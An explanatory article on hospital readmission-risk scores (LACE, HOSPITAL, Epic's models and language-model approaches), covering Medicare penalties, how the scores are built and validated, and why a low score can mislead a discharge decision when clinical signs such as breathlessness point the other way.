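# Hospital readmission-risk models and the decision to discharge: how a low score can outweigh clinical signs, and which safeguards help

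## What a readmission score measures and what a discharge decision asks

A hospital readmission is an unplanned return to hospital within a set time, usually 30 days, after discharge from an earlier stay, called the index admission. Many hospitals estimate each patient's chance of readmission with a readmission-risk model, a formula or trained program that uses data from the electronic health record (EHR). The model's output, a number or a colour on a screen, is the patient's risk score. The models were meant for choosing who should get extra help after discharge, but a doctor considering whether to send a patient home can see the same score and may take a low one as a sign that the patient is ready to leave. Whether it is such a sign depends on what the score estimates.

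### Readmissions and the penalties for them

*Outpatient Follow-Up Visits to Reduce 30-Day All-Cause Readmissions for Heart Failure, COPD*, a review of studies of clinic visits after discharge, cites an estimate of 3.8 million hospital readmissions in the United States in 2018, at an average cost of $15,200 each. Heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly for the body's needs and fluid collects in the lungs and legs, is among the leading causes. About one million index admissions for heart failure that year were followed by 233,000 readmissions, close to one in four.

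American hospitals also have a direct financial reason to reduce readmissions. Since October 2012, Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has cut its payments to hospitals whose patients return more often than expected. It does this under the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which the Affordable Care Act created. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, lists six conditions and procedures that count towards the penalties in its *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*: heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, coronary bypass surgery, and planned hip or knee replacement. Sepsis will count from fiscal year 2030, according to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System and Long-Term Care Hospital Prospective* (2026).

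CMS counts unplanned returns to the same hospital or to another hospital in the programme as readmissions, whatever the diagnosis. If a heart failure patient breaks a hip in the third week after discharge and is admitted again, that counts as a heart failure readmission.

CMS calculates an excess readmission ratio for each condition. HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System and Long-Term Care* (2026), a summary of the current payment rule by an association of hospital finance managers, describes the ratio as the number of readmissions predicted from the hospital's own performance and mix of patients, divided by the number expected at an average hospital with the same mix. A hospital with 55 predicted and 50 expected readmissions has a ratio of 1.10. Since fiscal 2019, CMS has judged each hospital against others with a similar share of patients who also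 have full Medicaid, the insurance for people on low incomes. The resulting cut can reach 3% and applies to the hospital's base payments for all its patients in traditional Medicare, including those with unrelated conditions.

Medicare penalizes most hospitals for readmissions, but most of the penalties are small. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions*, reported that 2,334 hospitals (80%) face penalties for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, up from 2,304 (78%) a year earlier. These penalties are the first to count readmissions of patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare. HFMA puts this year's projected penalty at 0.48% of Medicare payments to the hospitals. For fiscal 2026, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *CMS: More hospitals to face higher readmission penalties in 2026* that 70.1% of hospitals would lose less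 than 1% and 8.1% would lose 1% or more. CMS expected the fiscal 2020 penalties to cost hospitals $563 million, according to the trade publication OR Manager.

### Did the penalties raise deaths?

A hospital can lower its readmission rate by treating patients better or by admitting fewer of the patients who come back. The second possibility led researchers to look at deaths.

In *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (2018), Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues studied 8.3 million hospital stays for heart failure, heart attack and pneumonia across four 30-month periods. Before the programme, the share of heart failure patients who died within 30 days of discharge was rising by 0.27 percentage points from one period to the next. The rise was 0.49 points after the programme was announced in 2010 and 0.52 points once the penalties began.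 The rate for pneumonia patients had been almost flat and then rose too, while the rate for heart attack patients did not. Deaths within 45 days of admission did not increase significantly over the earlier trend for any of the three conditions.

Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After*, came to the opposite conclusion from largely the same kind of records. They tested whether the trend in monthly death rates from 2006 to 2014 changed when Medicare announced the programme or when the penalties started. The death rate for heart failure rose by 0.004 percentage points a month before the announcement, 0.010 after it and 0.006 under the penalties, and neither change in the trend was statistically significant. A more flexible analysis put the upturn in 2007, three years too early for the programme to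 have caused it. Readmissions, by contrast, turned sharply downwards in 2010.

Both groups accept that more heart failure patients were dying after discharge. In the unadjusted figures of Khera and colleagues, the death rate after discharge rose from 7.4% in 2006 to 9.2% in 2014, while readmissions fell from 23.0% to 21.4%. The groups disagree about what would have happened without the programme. If the rise in deaths had been accelerating since 2007, a comparison of 30-month blocks will show an excess in the later blocks, but a test for a sudden change in trend in 2010 or 2012 will not detect one. Part of the rise may reflect a shift in where patients died, since heart failure deaths in hospital fell from 4.3% to 3.5%. That shift cannot explain all of it, because the combined rate of deaths in hospital and after discharge still rose from 12.7% to 13.6%, among patients who were on average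 sicker.

A national trend is weak evidence of cause. In *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, Gupta (2021) compared hospitals that faced stronger and weaker pressure from the penalties. He estimated that hospitals' response to the penalties explained two-thirds of the fall in readmissions, as well as a fall in heart attack deaths. Better care accounted for about half of the drop in readmissions, and selective admission of returning patients explained the rest.

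The claim that the programme caused deaths among heart failure patients remains unproven, and for heart attacks the evidence points to a benefit. The dispute still matters for risk scores because Wadhera and colleagues found that the added deaths occurred mainly among patients who never came back to hospital. A patient who dies at home in the second week counts as not readmitted, and looks the same as one who recovered in data that record only readmissions. In *Trends in Mortality After Incident Hospitalization for Heart Failure Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, Vohra, Moghtaderi and colleagues (2024) followed 1.26 million people after a first heart failure admission between 2008 and 2018. They found that deaths in hospital fell sharply, but mortality after discharge showed little or no improvement.

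### How to read a score

Suppose a model gives a patient a risk score of 12%. If the model is accurate, about 12 of every 100 patients with similar records were readmitted within 30 days. Hospitals often turn the score into a label by setting a threshold at which a patient no longer counts as low risk. This patient would be labeled low risk with a threshold of 15% but not with a threshold of 10%, even though the patient's condition is the same.

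Discrimination is the model's ability to rank patients by risk. It is usually measured by the AUROC, or C-statistic, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who came back had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. For example, suppose two patients who came back had scores of 30% and 12%, and two who did not had scores of 20% and 8%. Matching each returning patient with each non-returning patient gives four pairs. The returning patient has the higher score in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

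Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed readmission rates. If 100 patients each have a score of 10% and ten return, the model is well calibrated at that level. If 20 return, it understates the risk by half. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, because halving every score changes neither the order nor the AUROC. Calibration matters particularly for low scores, since a doctor who reads "5%" is relying on the number itself rather than the patient's rank.

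The remaining measures depend on the threshold. The table sorts 1,000 heart failure patients by label and outcome; the figures are invented.

| | Came back within 30 days | Did not come back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | 140 | 320 | 460 |
| Low-risk label | 60 | 480 | 540 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of readmitted patients who were labelled high risk, here 140 of 200, or 70%. Specificity is the share of patients who were not readmitted who were labelled low risk, here 480 of 800, or 60%. A lower threshold would catch more of the patients who return, but would also label more of the other patients high risk.

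A likelihood ratio is the factor by which a finding multiplies the odds of an outcome. In this example, 30% of the patients who were readmitted had a low-risk label, compared with 60% of those who were not, so the label's likelihood ratio is 0.5. Without the label, the odds of readmission are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4, which is a 20% chance. The label halves the odds to 1 to 8, a chance of about 11%. This matches the table, in which 60 of the 540 low-risk patients came back.

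The same arithmetic applies to a sign that a doctor sees at the bedside. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 2, another invented figure, would raise the odds from 1 to 8 back to 1 to 4, cancelling the label's effect. The multiplication is valid only if the sign adds information that the score does not already contain.

Real models perform similarly. At Zuckerberg San Francisco General, a public hospital, a commercial model had an AUROC of 0.72 and a sensitivity of 79.7%, according to *Reducing Readmissions in the Safety Net Through AI and Automation* (2025). About one in five of the patients who returned had therefore scored below the threshold. Of the patients the model flagged, 21.3% returned.

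### What the scores were designed for

A tool that misses one readmission in five, and is wrong about most of the patients it flags, can still be very useful if a flag leads to a phone call or an early clinic appointment, which was the intended use. *Risk Prediction Models for Hospital Readmission* (Kansagara, Englander and colleagues, 2011), a review for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, gave two reasons for the growing interest in these models. Supporting patients in the move from hospital to home takes a lot of staff time, and a model could direct that support to those at greatest risk. Payers also need to allow for differences between hospitals' patients when they compare hospitals. Neither reason involved choosing the day a patient leaves. To target support, the reviewers wanted a score early enough in the stay to start discharge planning, before anyone can know how the patient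 will look on the last day.

The San Francisco programme shows how a readmission score is meant to be used. Heart failure accounted for more than 40% of the hospital's unplanned readmissions, and the hospital risked losing $1.2 million a year if it missed its targets. Staff used the score to make high-priority follow-up referrals, and a team of specialists met monthly to plan medical and social care for the patients with the highest scores. A separate checklist covered readiness for discharge and called for removing excess fluid from every heart failure patient before they left, whatever their score. Readmissions after heart failure fell from 27.9% to 23.9%, and the risk of death also fell. *Reducing Readmissions in the Safety Net Through AI and Automation* states that the study cannot separate the model's effect from that of the checklist and the other changes, so the results support only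 the programme as a whole.

### Two questions about one patient

In this hypothetical case, a 72-year-old is admitted as an emergency with heart failure. The patient had no emergency visits or admissions in the previous year, and on day three the hospital's model, which gives weight to such visits, labels the patient low risk. That day, the doctor sees that walking across the room leaves the patient short of breath.

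The score measures how often patients with similar records came back to the hospital. The doctor must instead judge whether this patient is fit to leave now and what would happen if discharge were delayed. Clinicians call fitness to leave "discharge readiness", which covers both the patient's health and the support at home.

A patient can be unready for discharge even when the readmission score is perfectly accurate. A score of 11%, for example, describes the readmission rate among a group of past patients, all of whom had already left hospital. Doctors had presumably judged most of them well enough to go. Applying that figure to a patient who still struggles to cross a room assumes that this patient is as ready to leave as they were, which is what the doctor is trying to decide.

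The choice between discharging a patient today and tomorrow also depends on how much another day in hospital would change the risk of readmission. An ordinary readmission model estimates the risk after discharge, not the effect of postponing it. Suppose one patient's chance of readmission is 35% today and would be 34% after another day, because the danger comes from unstable housing and missed medicines. Another patient's chance is 12% today and would be 6% after one more day of treatment to remove fluid. The second patient has the lower score but would benefit far more from staying.

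The score is still relevant to the 72-year-old. A year without hospital visits counts in the patient's favour, and a doctor who sees one patient at a time may have a poor sense of how often such patients return. The score can help decide how soon the clinic should see the patient and whether a nurse should telephone in the first week. Before arranging either, the doctor needs to know why the patient is breathless on day three, whether fluid remains in the lungs, and whether another day of treatment would clear it.

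## Building a readmission model

Developers build a readmission model from the records of past hospital stays. They mark which patients came back and fit a formula that predicts those returns from the rest of the record. Before fitting it, they have to choose which stays to include, which returns to count and when the model should make its prediction. These choices limit what a low score can mean for the breathless 72-year-old, whichever algorithm they use.

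### Stays, returns and the moment of prediction

A score can describe only the kinds of patients whose hospital stays were used to build it. For the LACE index, a widely used score named after its four inputs, van Walraven, Dhalla and colleagues followed 4,812 patients who went home from 11 hospitals in Ontario (*Derivation and validation of an index to predict early death*, 2010). They enrolled only adults who had a telephone, were cognitively intact and did not live in a nursing home. The average participant was 61, and three-quarters had none of the chronic diseases that the index counts. The data therefore include few patients with dementia, and the developers warn that the index is unreliable for groups they did not study.

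The HOSPITAL score, also named after its inputs, covers only patients on medical wards. Donzé, Aujesky and colleagues derived it in *Potentially avoidable 30-day hospital readmissions in medical patients* (2013). Donzé, Williams and colleagues then tested it in *International Validity of the HOSPITAL Score* (2016) on 117,065 discharges from nine hospitals in four countries. They excluded stays of a day or less, transfers to other acute hospitals and patients who left against medical advice.

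The two scores also predict different events. Van Walraven and colleagues contacted patients or their relatives a month after discharge and counted deaths, including those at home, together with unplanned readmissions. The HOSPITAL score predicts only potentially avoidable readmissions to the same hospital. A program uses diagnosis codes to exclude foreseeable readmissions, such as those for chemotherapy, and those involving an organ system unaffected in the first stay. It would probably exclude the heart failure patient who breaks a hip in the third week, whom Medicare counts. About 15% of discharges from the nine hospitals led to a readmission, but only 9.7% led to one that the program classified as potentially avoidable.

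Other developers define readmission differently, often because of what their data contain. Gallagher, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring*, had data only on returns to the three hospitals of Duke University's health system in North Carolina. Ghosh, Khezrimotlagh and colleagues, in *Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions*, predicted return visits to an emergency department, despite the title. Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity-0826-4B*, describe the newest model from Epic, a company that sells EHR software. They exclude returns within 24 hours of discharge because many are transfers or recording errors. But this also excludes patients who go home breathless and come back the same night, and a discharging doctor would want to know about them.

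A readmission score is most useful early in the stay, when some of its inputs are not yet available. Both LACE and the HOSPITAL score need the length of stay, which nobody knows for certain until the patient leaves. LACE also needs a count of chronic diseases, which Donzé and colleagues note usually comes from billing codes and so arrives after discharge. *The Early HOSPITAL Score to Predict 30-Day Readmission Soon After Hospitalization* describes a variant that can use blood results from the first 24 hours. Ghosh and colleagues describe a trade-off between timeliness and accuracy, since the fullest data arrive too late to act on. The best of their models, which used only diagnosis codes, procedure codes and a disease count, reached an AUROC of 0.57.

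### The point tables, and the 72-year-old's scores

Van Walraven and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, to narrow 48 candidate variables to four. To make a table of points that a clinician could add up, they divided each variable's coefficient by the smallest one and rounded the result. An emergency admission multiplied the odds of death or readmission by 1.84, and each point on the Charlson index, a weighted count of chronic diseases, multiplied them by 1.21. The coefficients are the logarithms of these figures, and the logarithm of 1.84 is 3.2 times that of 1.21, so an emergency admission adds 3 points.

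The right-hand column shows the scoring for the 72-year-old, who came in as an emergency with heart failure, had no hospital visits in the previous year and might go home on day three.

| LACE item | Points | The 72-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| **L**ength of stay | Under 1 day: 0; 1 day: 1; 2 days: 2; 3 days: 3; 4–6 days: 4; 7–13 days: 5; 14 days or more: 7 | 3 |
| **A**cute (emergency) admission | Yes: 3 | 3 |
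| **C**omorbidity (Charlson index) | 0: 0; 1: 1; 2: 2; 3: 3; 4 or more: 5 | 2 |
| **E**mergency department visits in the previous 6 months | 0: 0; 1: 1; 2: 2; 3: 3; 4 or more: 4 | 0 |
| Total | 0 to 19 | 8 |

In the version of the Charlson index that LACE uses, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), mild liver disease and cancer each count for 2 points. A past heart attack, a stroke, disease of the leg arteries and uncomplicated diabetes each count for 1. Dementia and connective tissue disease each count for 3, severe liver disease and HIV for 4, and cancer that has spread for 6.

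A total of 8 corresponds to an expected 8.7% risk of death or unplanned readmission within 30 days. Van Walraven and colleagues set no threshold for high risk, but later users commonly chose 10, which puts the 72-year-old at low risk. *Applicability of a previously validated readmission predictive index in medical patients* covers 127,550 patients in Singapore. Of those with 10 points or more, 18.4% came back within 30 days, compared with 4.9% of those with fewer.

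| HOSPITAL item | Points | The 72-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Low **h**aemoglobin at discharge (under 12 g/dL) | 1 | 0 |
| Discharge from an **o**ncology service | 2 | 0 |
| Low **s**odium at discharge (under 135 mmol/L) | 1 | 0 |
| Any coded **p**rocedure during the stay | 1 | 0 |
| **I**ndex admission **t**ype urgent or emergency | 1 | 1 |
| **A**dmissions in the previous year | 0–1: 0; 2–5: 2; more than 5: 5 | 0 |
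| **L**ength of stay 5 days or more | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 0 to 13 | 1 |

This is the 2016 version; the original also gave points for a single admission in the previous year. Totals of 0 to 4 mean low risk, 5 or 6 intermediate and 7 or more high. In the nine hospitals, a potentially avoidable readmission followed 5.8% of low-risk discharges, 11.9% of intermediate-risk discharges and 22.8% of high-risk discharges.

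The patient scores one point if their blood results were normal and they had no procedure. They may well have had one, because a CT scan counts as a procedure and about three-quarters of the patients in the 2016 test had at least one. But even with a scan, low haemoglobin and low sodium, the patient would score 4, which is still low risk.

Neither table includes symptoms or vital signs, so breathlessness on crossing a room adds nothing to either total. But if the patient's record also listed COPD, the Charlson index would rise to 4 and LACE to 11, above the usual threshold, even if the patient's breathing were unchanged. The candidate variables for LACE included the season of discharge and whether the patient lived alone, but no vital signs. *Heart Failure Readmission Prevention Strategies*, a review of treatments and follow-up, lists other gaps in LACE, including social support, memory problems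 and whether patients take their medicines.

The expected risk of 8.7% also looks low beside the national figures, in which nearly one in four heart failure stays led to a readmission. LACE was fitted to medical and surgical patients, only 8% of whom died or were readmitted. Van Walraven and colleagues recommended the index for research and quality assurance, and advised against using it to make decisions about individual patients until it had been validated further.

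### A longer stay raises the score

Both tables add points for time spent in hospital. If nothing else in the 72-year-old's record changes, the scores depend on the day of discharge as follows.

| Length of stay | LACE | Expected risk on LACE | HOSPITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 7 | 7.3% | 1 |
| 3 days | 8 | 8.7% | 1 |
| 4 days | 9 | 10.3% | 1 |
| 5 days | 9 | 10.3% | 3 |
| 7 days | 10 | 12.2% | 3 |
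| 14 days | 12 | 17.0% | 3 |

The same patient gets a low-risk label if the doctor sends them home on day three, but a high-risk label if the doctor keeps them until day seven to clear fluid from their lungs.

The points for length of stay are a fair summary of the data, because patients who stay longer tend to be sicker and sicker patients come back more often, but they do not show that the extra days cause readmissions. Donzé and colleagues likewise note that low haemoglobin predicts readmission, but they would not assume that a transfusion lowers the risk. Length of stay is easier to misread because the doctor chooses it. When a doctor compares two possible discharge dates, the earlier one never scores worse.

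The 12-item PAR-Risk score, described in *Development of a predictive score for potentially avoidable hospital readmissions*, follows the same pattern as these two scores. It adds 3 points for a stay of more than four days and includes no vital signs or symptoms.

### Penalised regression and Epic's first model

A hospital's records offer thousands of possible inputs, far more than anyone could put in a point table. Logistic regression can handle many of them at once by giving each input *x* a coefficient *b*:

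log(odds of readmission) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

With too many inputs, the coefficients start to fit accidents in the data. If the only three patients on a rare drug all happened to come back, ordinary regression would treat the drug as a strong warning. Penalised regression discourages this by charging for every coefficient. In the variety called LASSO, the computer looks for the coefficients that minimise

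(misfit to the data) + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₖ|)

The developers choose λ, which sets the strength of LASSO's penalty on coefficients, usually by checking which value predicts best in patients whose data were not used to fit the model. An input stays in the model only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty it adds. Otherwise, its coefficient shrinks to exactly zero. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, such as past admissions and past emergency visits, LASSO often keeps one and drops the other. It can also drop an input that staff record for only a few patients, even if that input matters a great deal for them.

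Epic built its first unplanned-readmission model with LASSO, using data from four hospitals. Gallagher and colleagues describe how the model worked at Duke, which switched it on in November 2017. The inputs were age, diagnoses, laboratory results, the number and classes of medicines, types of orders, and past use of care. Epic did not allow Duke to publish the individual variables or their weights. The published categories include no vital signs or symptoms, although a doctor's concern might affect the score indirectly, for example if the doctor orders a new test.

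The software recalculated the score, from 0 to 100, every four hours and showed it in the staff's patient lists in red, yellow or green. Duke's case managers and clinicians estimated that they could give extra help at about a quarter of discharges, so the hospitals set red to cover the top 25% of scores, yellow the next 25% and green the remaining half, which in practice meant scores below 14. A green label therefore meant that a patient scored in the lower half of the hospitals' patients, and half would have been green however sick they were as a group.

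The model's AUROC at the three hospitals ranged from 0.716 to 0.760 for all adults and from 0.676 to 0.695 for general medicine patients. Gallagher and colleagues calculated these figures from each patient's highest score during the stay. A doctor on day three sees only the latest score, which may be lower.

### Random forests and boosted trees

Unless a regression includes terms for interactions between inputs, each input has the same effect on the log odds in every patient. In a decision tree, an input's effect can depend on the other inputs. A tree might first split patients by whether they had an admission in the past year and then, only among those who did, by whether their sodium is low. A patient's predicted risk is the readmission rate among past patients in the same final group. A single large tree fits chance patterns in the data as readily as an unpenalised regression does, so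 developers combine many trees.

In a random forest, the computer grows each tree on a random sample of patients and considers only a random selection of inputs at each split. The forest's estimate is the average of the trees' estimates, so their individual errors partly cancel out. Boosting builds trees in sequence. The first tree makes a rough prediction, the second predicts the first tree's errors, and each later tree corrects the running total by a small amount. *Machine learning techniques in hospital readmission prediction*, a review of 173 studies published between 2012 and 2025, counted 137 that used boosting, 115 that used logistic regression and 106 that used random forests.

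Najafi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV*, compared prediction methods on the same patients. They used 422,622 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a research database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital, and prepared the data in three ways. With the preparation that suited each method best, boosted trees reached an AUROC of 0.741, logistic regression 0.716 and a random forest 0.711. The best boosted model scored 0.743 in repeated testing.

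Boosting helps modestly, but the choice of inputs still matters. Najafi and colleagues left out vital signs because they were sparser or less standardised in the database than diagnoses, procedures, laboratory results and medicines. They included where each patient went after discharge, so their model could not run in that form on day three.

### Missing data

A model needs a value for every input, so developers must decide what to enter when one is missing. Donzé and colleagues treated missing blood results as normal, which affected 5.9% of haemoglobin values and 3.4% of sodium values. Najafi and colleagues entered zero for a patient with no tests of a given organ system. With either method, an untested patient can look the same as one with good results. This often does no harm, since doctors order fewer tests for patients who seem well, but forgetting to order a needed test can also lower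 a patient's score.

Old results cause a similar problem. *The HOSPITAL score as a predictor of 30 day readmission* covers a community hospital in Springfield, Illinois, where staff had measured haemoglobin on the day of discharge in only 11% of stays, and sodium in 54%. Without a result from that day, the score relies on an earlier sample, which may no longer reflect the patient's condition. A field can also be uninformative even when it is filled in for every patient. In *Augmenting the Hospital Score with social risk factors*, a study of heart attack patients, a quirk of the record system marked every patient as having had a procedure, so the researchers dropped the item.

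Developers can instead let the model use the fact that a result is missing. In Epic's newest model, a blank result for some types of test has its own code, and another code records that staff have taken a sample, even before the result is back.

### Language models and simulated records

That newest model, Curiosity-0826-4B, learns to predict the next event in a patient's coded record, such as a diagnosis, a laboratory result or an admission, much as a language model learns to predict the next word in a text. Epic trained it on a database covering more than 300 million patients. To estimate the risk of readmission, the model starts from the record at discharge and generates 80 possible continuations. If 12 of them contain an admission within 30 days, the estimate is 15%.

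Nagarathnam and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.799 for the new version in adults, compared with 0.772 for the previous version and 0.719 for a conventionally trained model. These are strong results for patients of all kinds. The only vital signs the new version includes are blood pressure, height, weight and body mass index. Changes in weight can reveal fluid building up or clearing in heart failure. The model does not use breathing rate, heart rate, oxygen saturation or free-text notes.

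Ordinary language models can process clinical notes. They break the text into short pieces called tokens and represent each as a list of numbers, which they adjust according to the surrounding words. "Short of breath" therefore gets different numbers after "denies" than after "still". Developers can pass a whole note's numbers to a classifier trained on past readmissions. Or they can put the patient's record in a prompt, ask whether the patient will be readmitted, and use the probability the model assigns to "yes" as the risk score.

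Prompting alone has worked poorly for predicting readmission. *REACT-LLM* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 language models data from patients' first 24 hours in intensive care, written out as text. On MIMIC-III, an older database from the same Boston hospital, their AUROCs ranged from 0.43 to 0.52, no better than guessing, while logistic regression reached 0.73. *MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) did better with a small model that runs on a laptop. Using the past year's record up to discharge, the model reached an AUROC of 0.671 without any training on readmissions, close to the 0.684 of boosted trees trained on up to 1,000 examples. Its probabilities were badly off until the researchers adjusted them with local data.

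Teams of language models have not solved the problem either. In *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction*, Hou, Fang and Wang (2026) had two models generate arguments from contrasting past patients and a third make the prediction. Their main system predicted readmission within 15 days correctly for 46% of MIMIC-IV patients, whereas answering "no" every time would have been correct for 54%. Conventional neural networks trained on records from before discharge were correct for 62% to 66% of the same patients, so the researchers' suggestion that such records carry little signal about what happens afterwards cannot fully explain the result. None of these three studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

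| Study | Data | Time of prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagarathnam and colleagues | Epic's database, coded events | Discharge | 0.799 |
| Najafi and colleagues | MIMIC-IV, coded data | After discharge | 0.743 |
| Lee and colleagues | MIMIC-IV, coded data as text | Discharge | 0.671 |
| Wang and colleagues | MIMIC-III, coded data as text | After 24 hours in intensive care | 0.43–0.52 |

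The rows cover different patients and define readmission differently, so small differences between their results mean little. The results don't establish how well any of these models would perform in a new hospital.

### What notes add, and when they arrive

A doctor or nurse would write in the notes that a patient could not cross the room without stopping, so notes might supply information that the point tables lack. In *Temporal Data Requirement for Predicting Unplanned Hospital Readmissions* (2026), models based on notes alone predicted readmission for hip and knee surgery patients better than models based on coded data alone. Najafi and colleagues cite an earlier MIMIC-IV study with a smaller gain, in which adding discharge summaries to coded data raised the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.727. Their own model did at least as well without notes, although on a somewhat different set of patients.

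Datta, Cui and colleagues (2025) report a much larger gain in *Improving Hospital Risk Prediction with Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal EHR Modeling*. They trained a language model on doctors' notes from MIMIC-III, had it write a prediction with reasons, and gave the result to a random forest along with the coded data. The AUROC rose from 0.673 with coded data alone to 0.845. This result needs repeating before a hospital relies on it, because the language model alone scored 0.506, close to guessing, so nearly all the improvement came from combining it with another weak predictor. The comparison models were also weak. Logistic regression scored 0.463, worse than chance, whereas Wang and colleagues got 0.73 from it with other inputs from the same database.

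Datta and colleagues got the timing right by excluding discharge summaries, which could have revealed the outcome. Discharge summaries are a poor input for a discharge decision anyway, because doctors write them after making the decision, they tend to describe a patient who is fit to leave, and some stays never get one.

Clinicians write progress notes and nursing notes during the stay, so developers can train a model on the notes as they stood at a given hour. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, picked a random moment before discharge in each of 702 MIMIC-III admissions. They gave the model only the notes written up to then and used the later ones to check its predictions. Training raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.80. The model predicted events later in the same stay, such as whether the patient would need a ventilator, but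 developers could apply the same method to readmission.

A model of this kind could take account of the 72-year-old's breathlessness on day three if someone recorded it before the software next calculated the score. If the doctor sees the patient struggling to breathe at 10 a.m. but doesn't type the note until 4 p.m., the noon score is still based on the previous day's notes.

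## Testing the model: what a low score does and does not tell you

A model nearly always performs better on the patients used to build it than on other patients. Before a hospital shows scores to its doctors, it needs to know how the model performs on patients whose outcomes were not used to fit it, and how many of those with low scores are readmitted.

### Old records, new hospitals and hidden scores

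Internal validation uses only the data collected for development. Developers can fit the model on some of the records and test it on the rest. When patients are few, they often use bootstrapping instead. They draw a random sample of the records, allowing repeats, refit the model on that sample, and compare the refitted model's AUROC on the sample with its AUROC on the full set. The average gap over many rounds estimates how much the original AUROC overstates the model's performance, and the developers subtract it. In *Predischarge blood count and nutritional risk marker patterns*, a study of readmissions after radiotherapy for a cancer behind the nose, this correction lowered the AUROC of a model based on blood counts and albumin from 0.659 to 0.615. The AUROC of a simpler clinical model fell from 0.537 to 0.476, so its slight apparent success came from fitting chance patterns.

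Temporal validation tests the model on later patients from the same hospital. *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* (Po, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this design in a study of 41,935 discharges from one centre. Temporal validation can reveal the effects of a new drug or a change in coding, but it can't show how the model would perform with a different laboratory, record system or local admission habits, because these mostly stay the same.

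In external validation, researchers apply a model's unchanged formula to another hospital's patients. *The Role of Machine Learning in Predicting Hospital Readmissions* (Sharda, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes five models that researchers developed for heart attack patients at Vanderbilt, in Tennessee. Their AUROCs were 0.69 to 0.70 there, but only 0.56 to 0.66 at Dartmouth-Hitchcock, in New Hampshire.

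These tests all use stored records, which are often tidier and more complete than the data available while the patient is still in hospital. In a silent trial, the software calculates scores for current patients, and researchers later compare the scores with what happened. Staff do not see the scores, because acting on them could change the outcome. For example, if a nurse saw a high score and arranged a clinic visit that prevented a readmission, a sound prediction would be counted as an error.

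A silent trial can reveal faults in a model that has passed every earlier test. *The silent trial* reports on a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants, whose AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50 in a silent trial. The researchers traced the failure to changes in the infants' ages, in which kidney was affected and in the image format. After corrections, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91. Silent trials can run inside an ordinary hospital service. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a London children's hospital stored hidden predictions of length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months. Readmission scores are well suited to silent trials because the outcome is known 30 days after discharge.

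### Three models at a Swiss hospital

Lucerne Cantonal Hospital, an 800-bed hospital in central Switzerland, began using Epic's record system in autumn 2019 and wanted to know whether the system's readmission model would work there. Hwang, Schuepfer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of EPIC’s Risk of Unplanned Readmission model, the LACE+ index*, compared the model with LACE+, an 11-variable extension of LACE, and with SQLape, a Swiss quality-of-care tool that predicts potentially avoidable readmissions.

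The researchers reconstructed all three scores as of 8 a.m. on the day of discharge for 23,116 patients who left the hospital in 2018. They counted only each patient's first stay. Of these patients, 1,181 (5.1%) came back to the same hospital within 30 days needing urgent treatment.

To adapt Epic's model for Switzerland, a specialist translated the American diagnosis codes, a pharmacist rebuilt the drug categories, and a laboratory analyst matched the blood tests. Hwang and colleagues also list the model's 27 inputs, which Epic had not allowed Duke to publish and none of which is a vital sign or symptom. They report that the development data came from 26 American hospitals, whereas the Duke researchers mention four.

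| | Epic | LACE+ | SQLape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (95% confidence interval) | 0.692 (0.676–0.708) | 0.703 (0.687–0.719) | 0.705 (0.690–0.720) |
| Average predicted risk (5.1% returned) | 8.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| Lowest-scoring group: predicted | 3.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Lowest-scoring group: returned | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Highest-scoring group: predicted | 20.0% | 11.0% | 9.3% |
| Highest-scoring group: returned | 15.5% | 14.6% | 15.5% |

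Each group holds about a tenth of the patients, except SQLape's lowest group, which holds 18% because many patients had the same score.

The three models ranked patients about equally well, and the differences in AUROC from SQLape were not statistically significant. But Epic's model overstated the risk of readmission at every level, probably in part because 16.9% of the patients in its development data had been readmitted, while LACE+ and SQLape understated it. SQLape's predictions implied that about 21 of the 4,289 patients in its lowest-risk group would be readmitted, but about 86 were.

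The AUROC does not show this difference. Statistical tests of calibration are only slightly more useful, because they reveal little about the direction or size of an error. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares predicted and observed returns group by group, rejected all three models at p < 0.001, but with 23,116 patients it would have detected even small errors.

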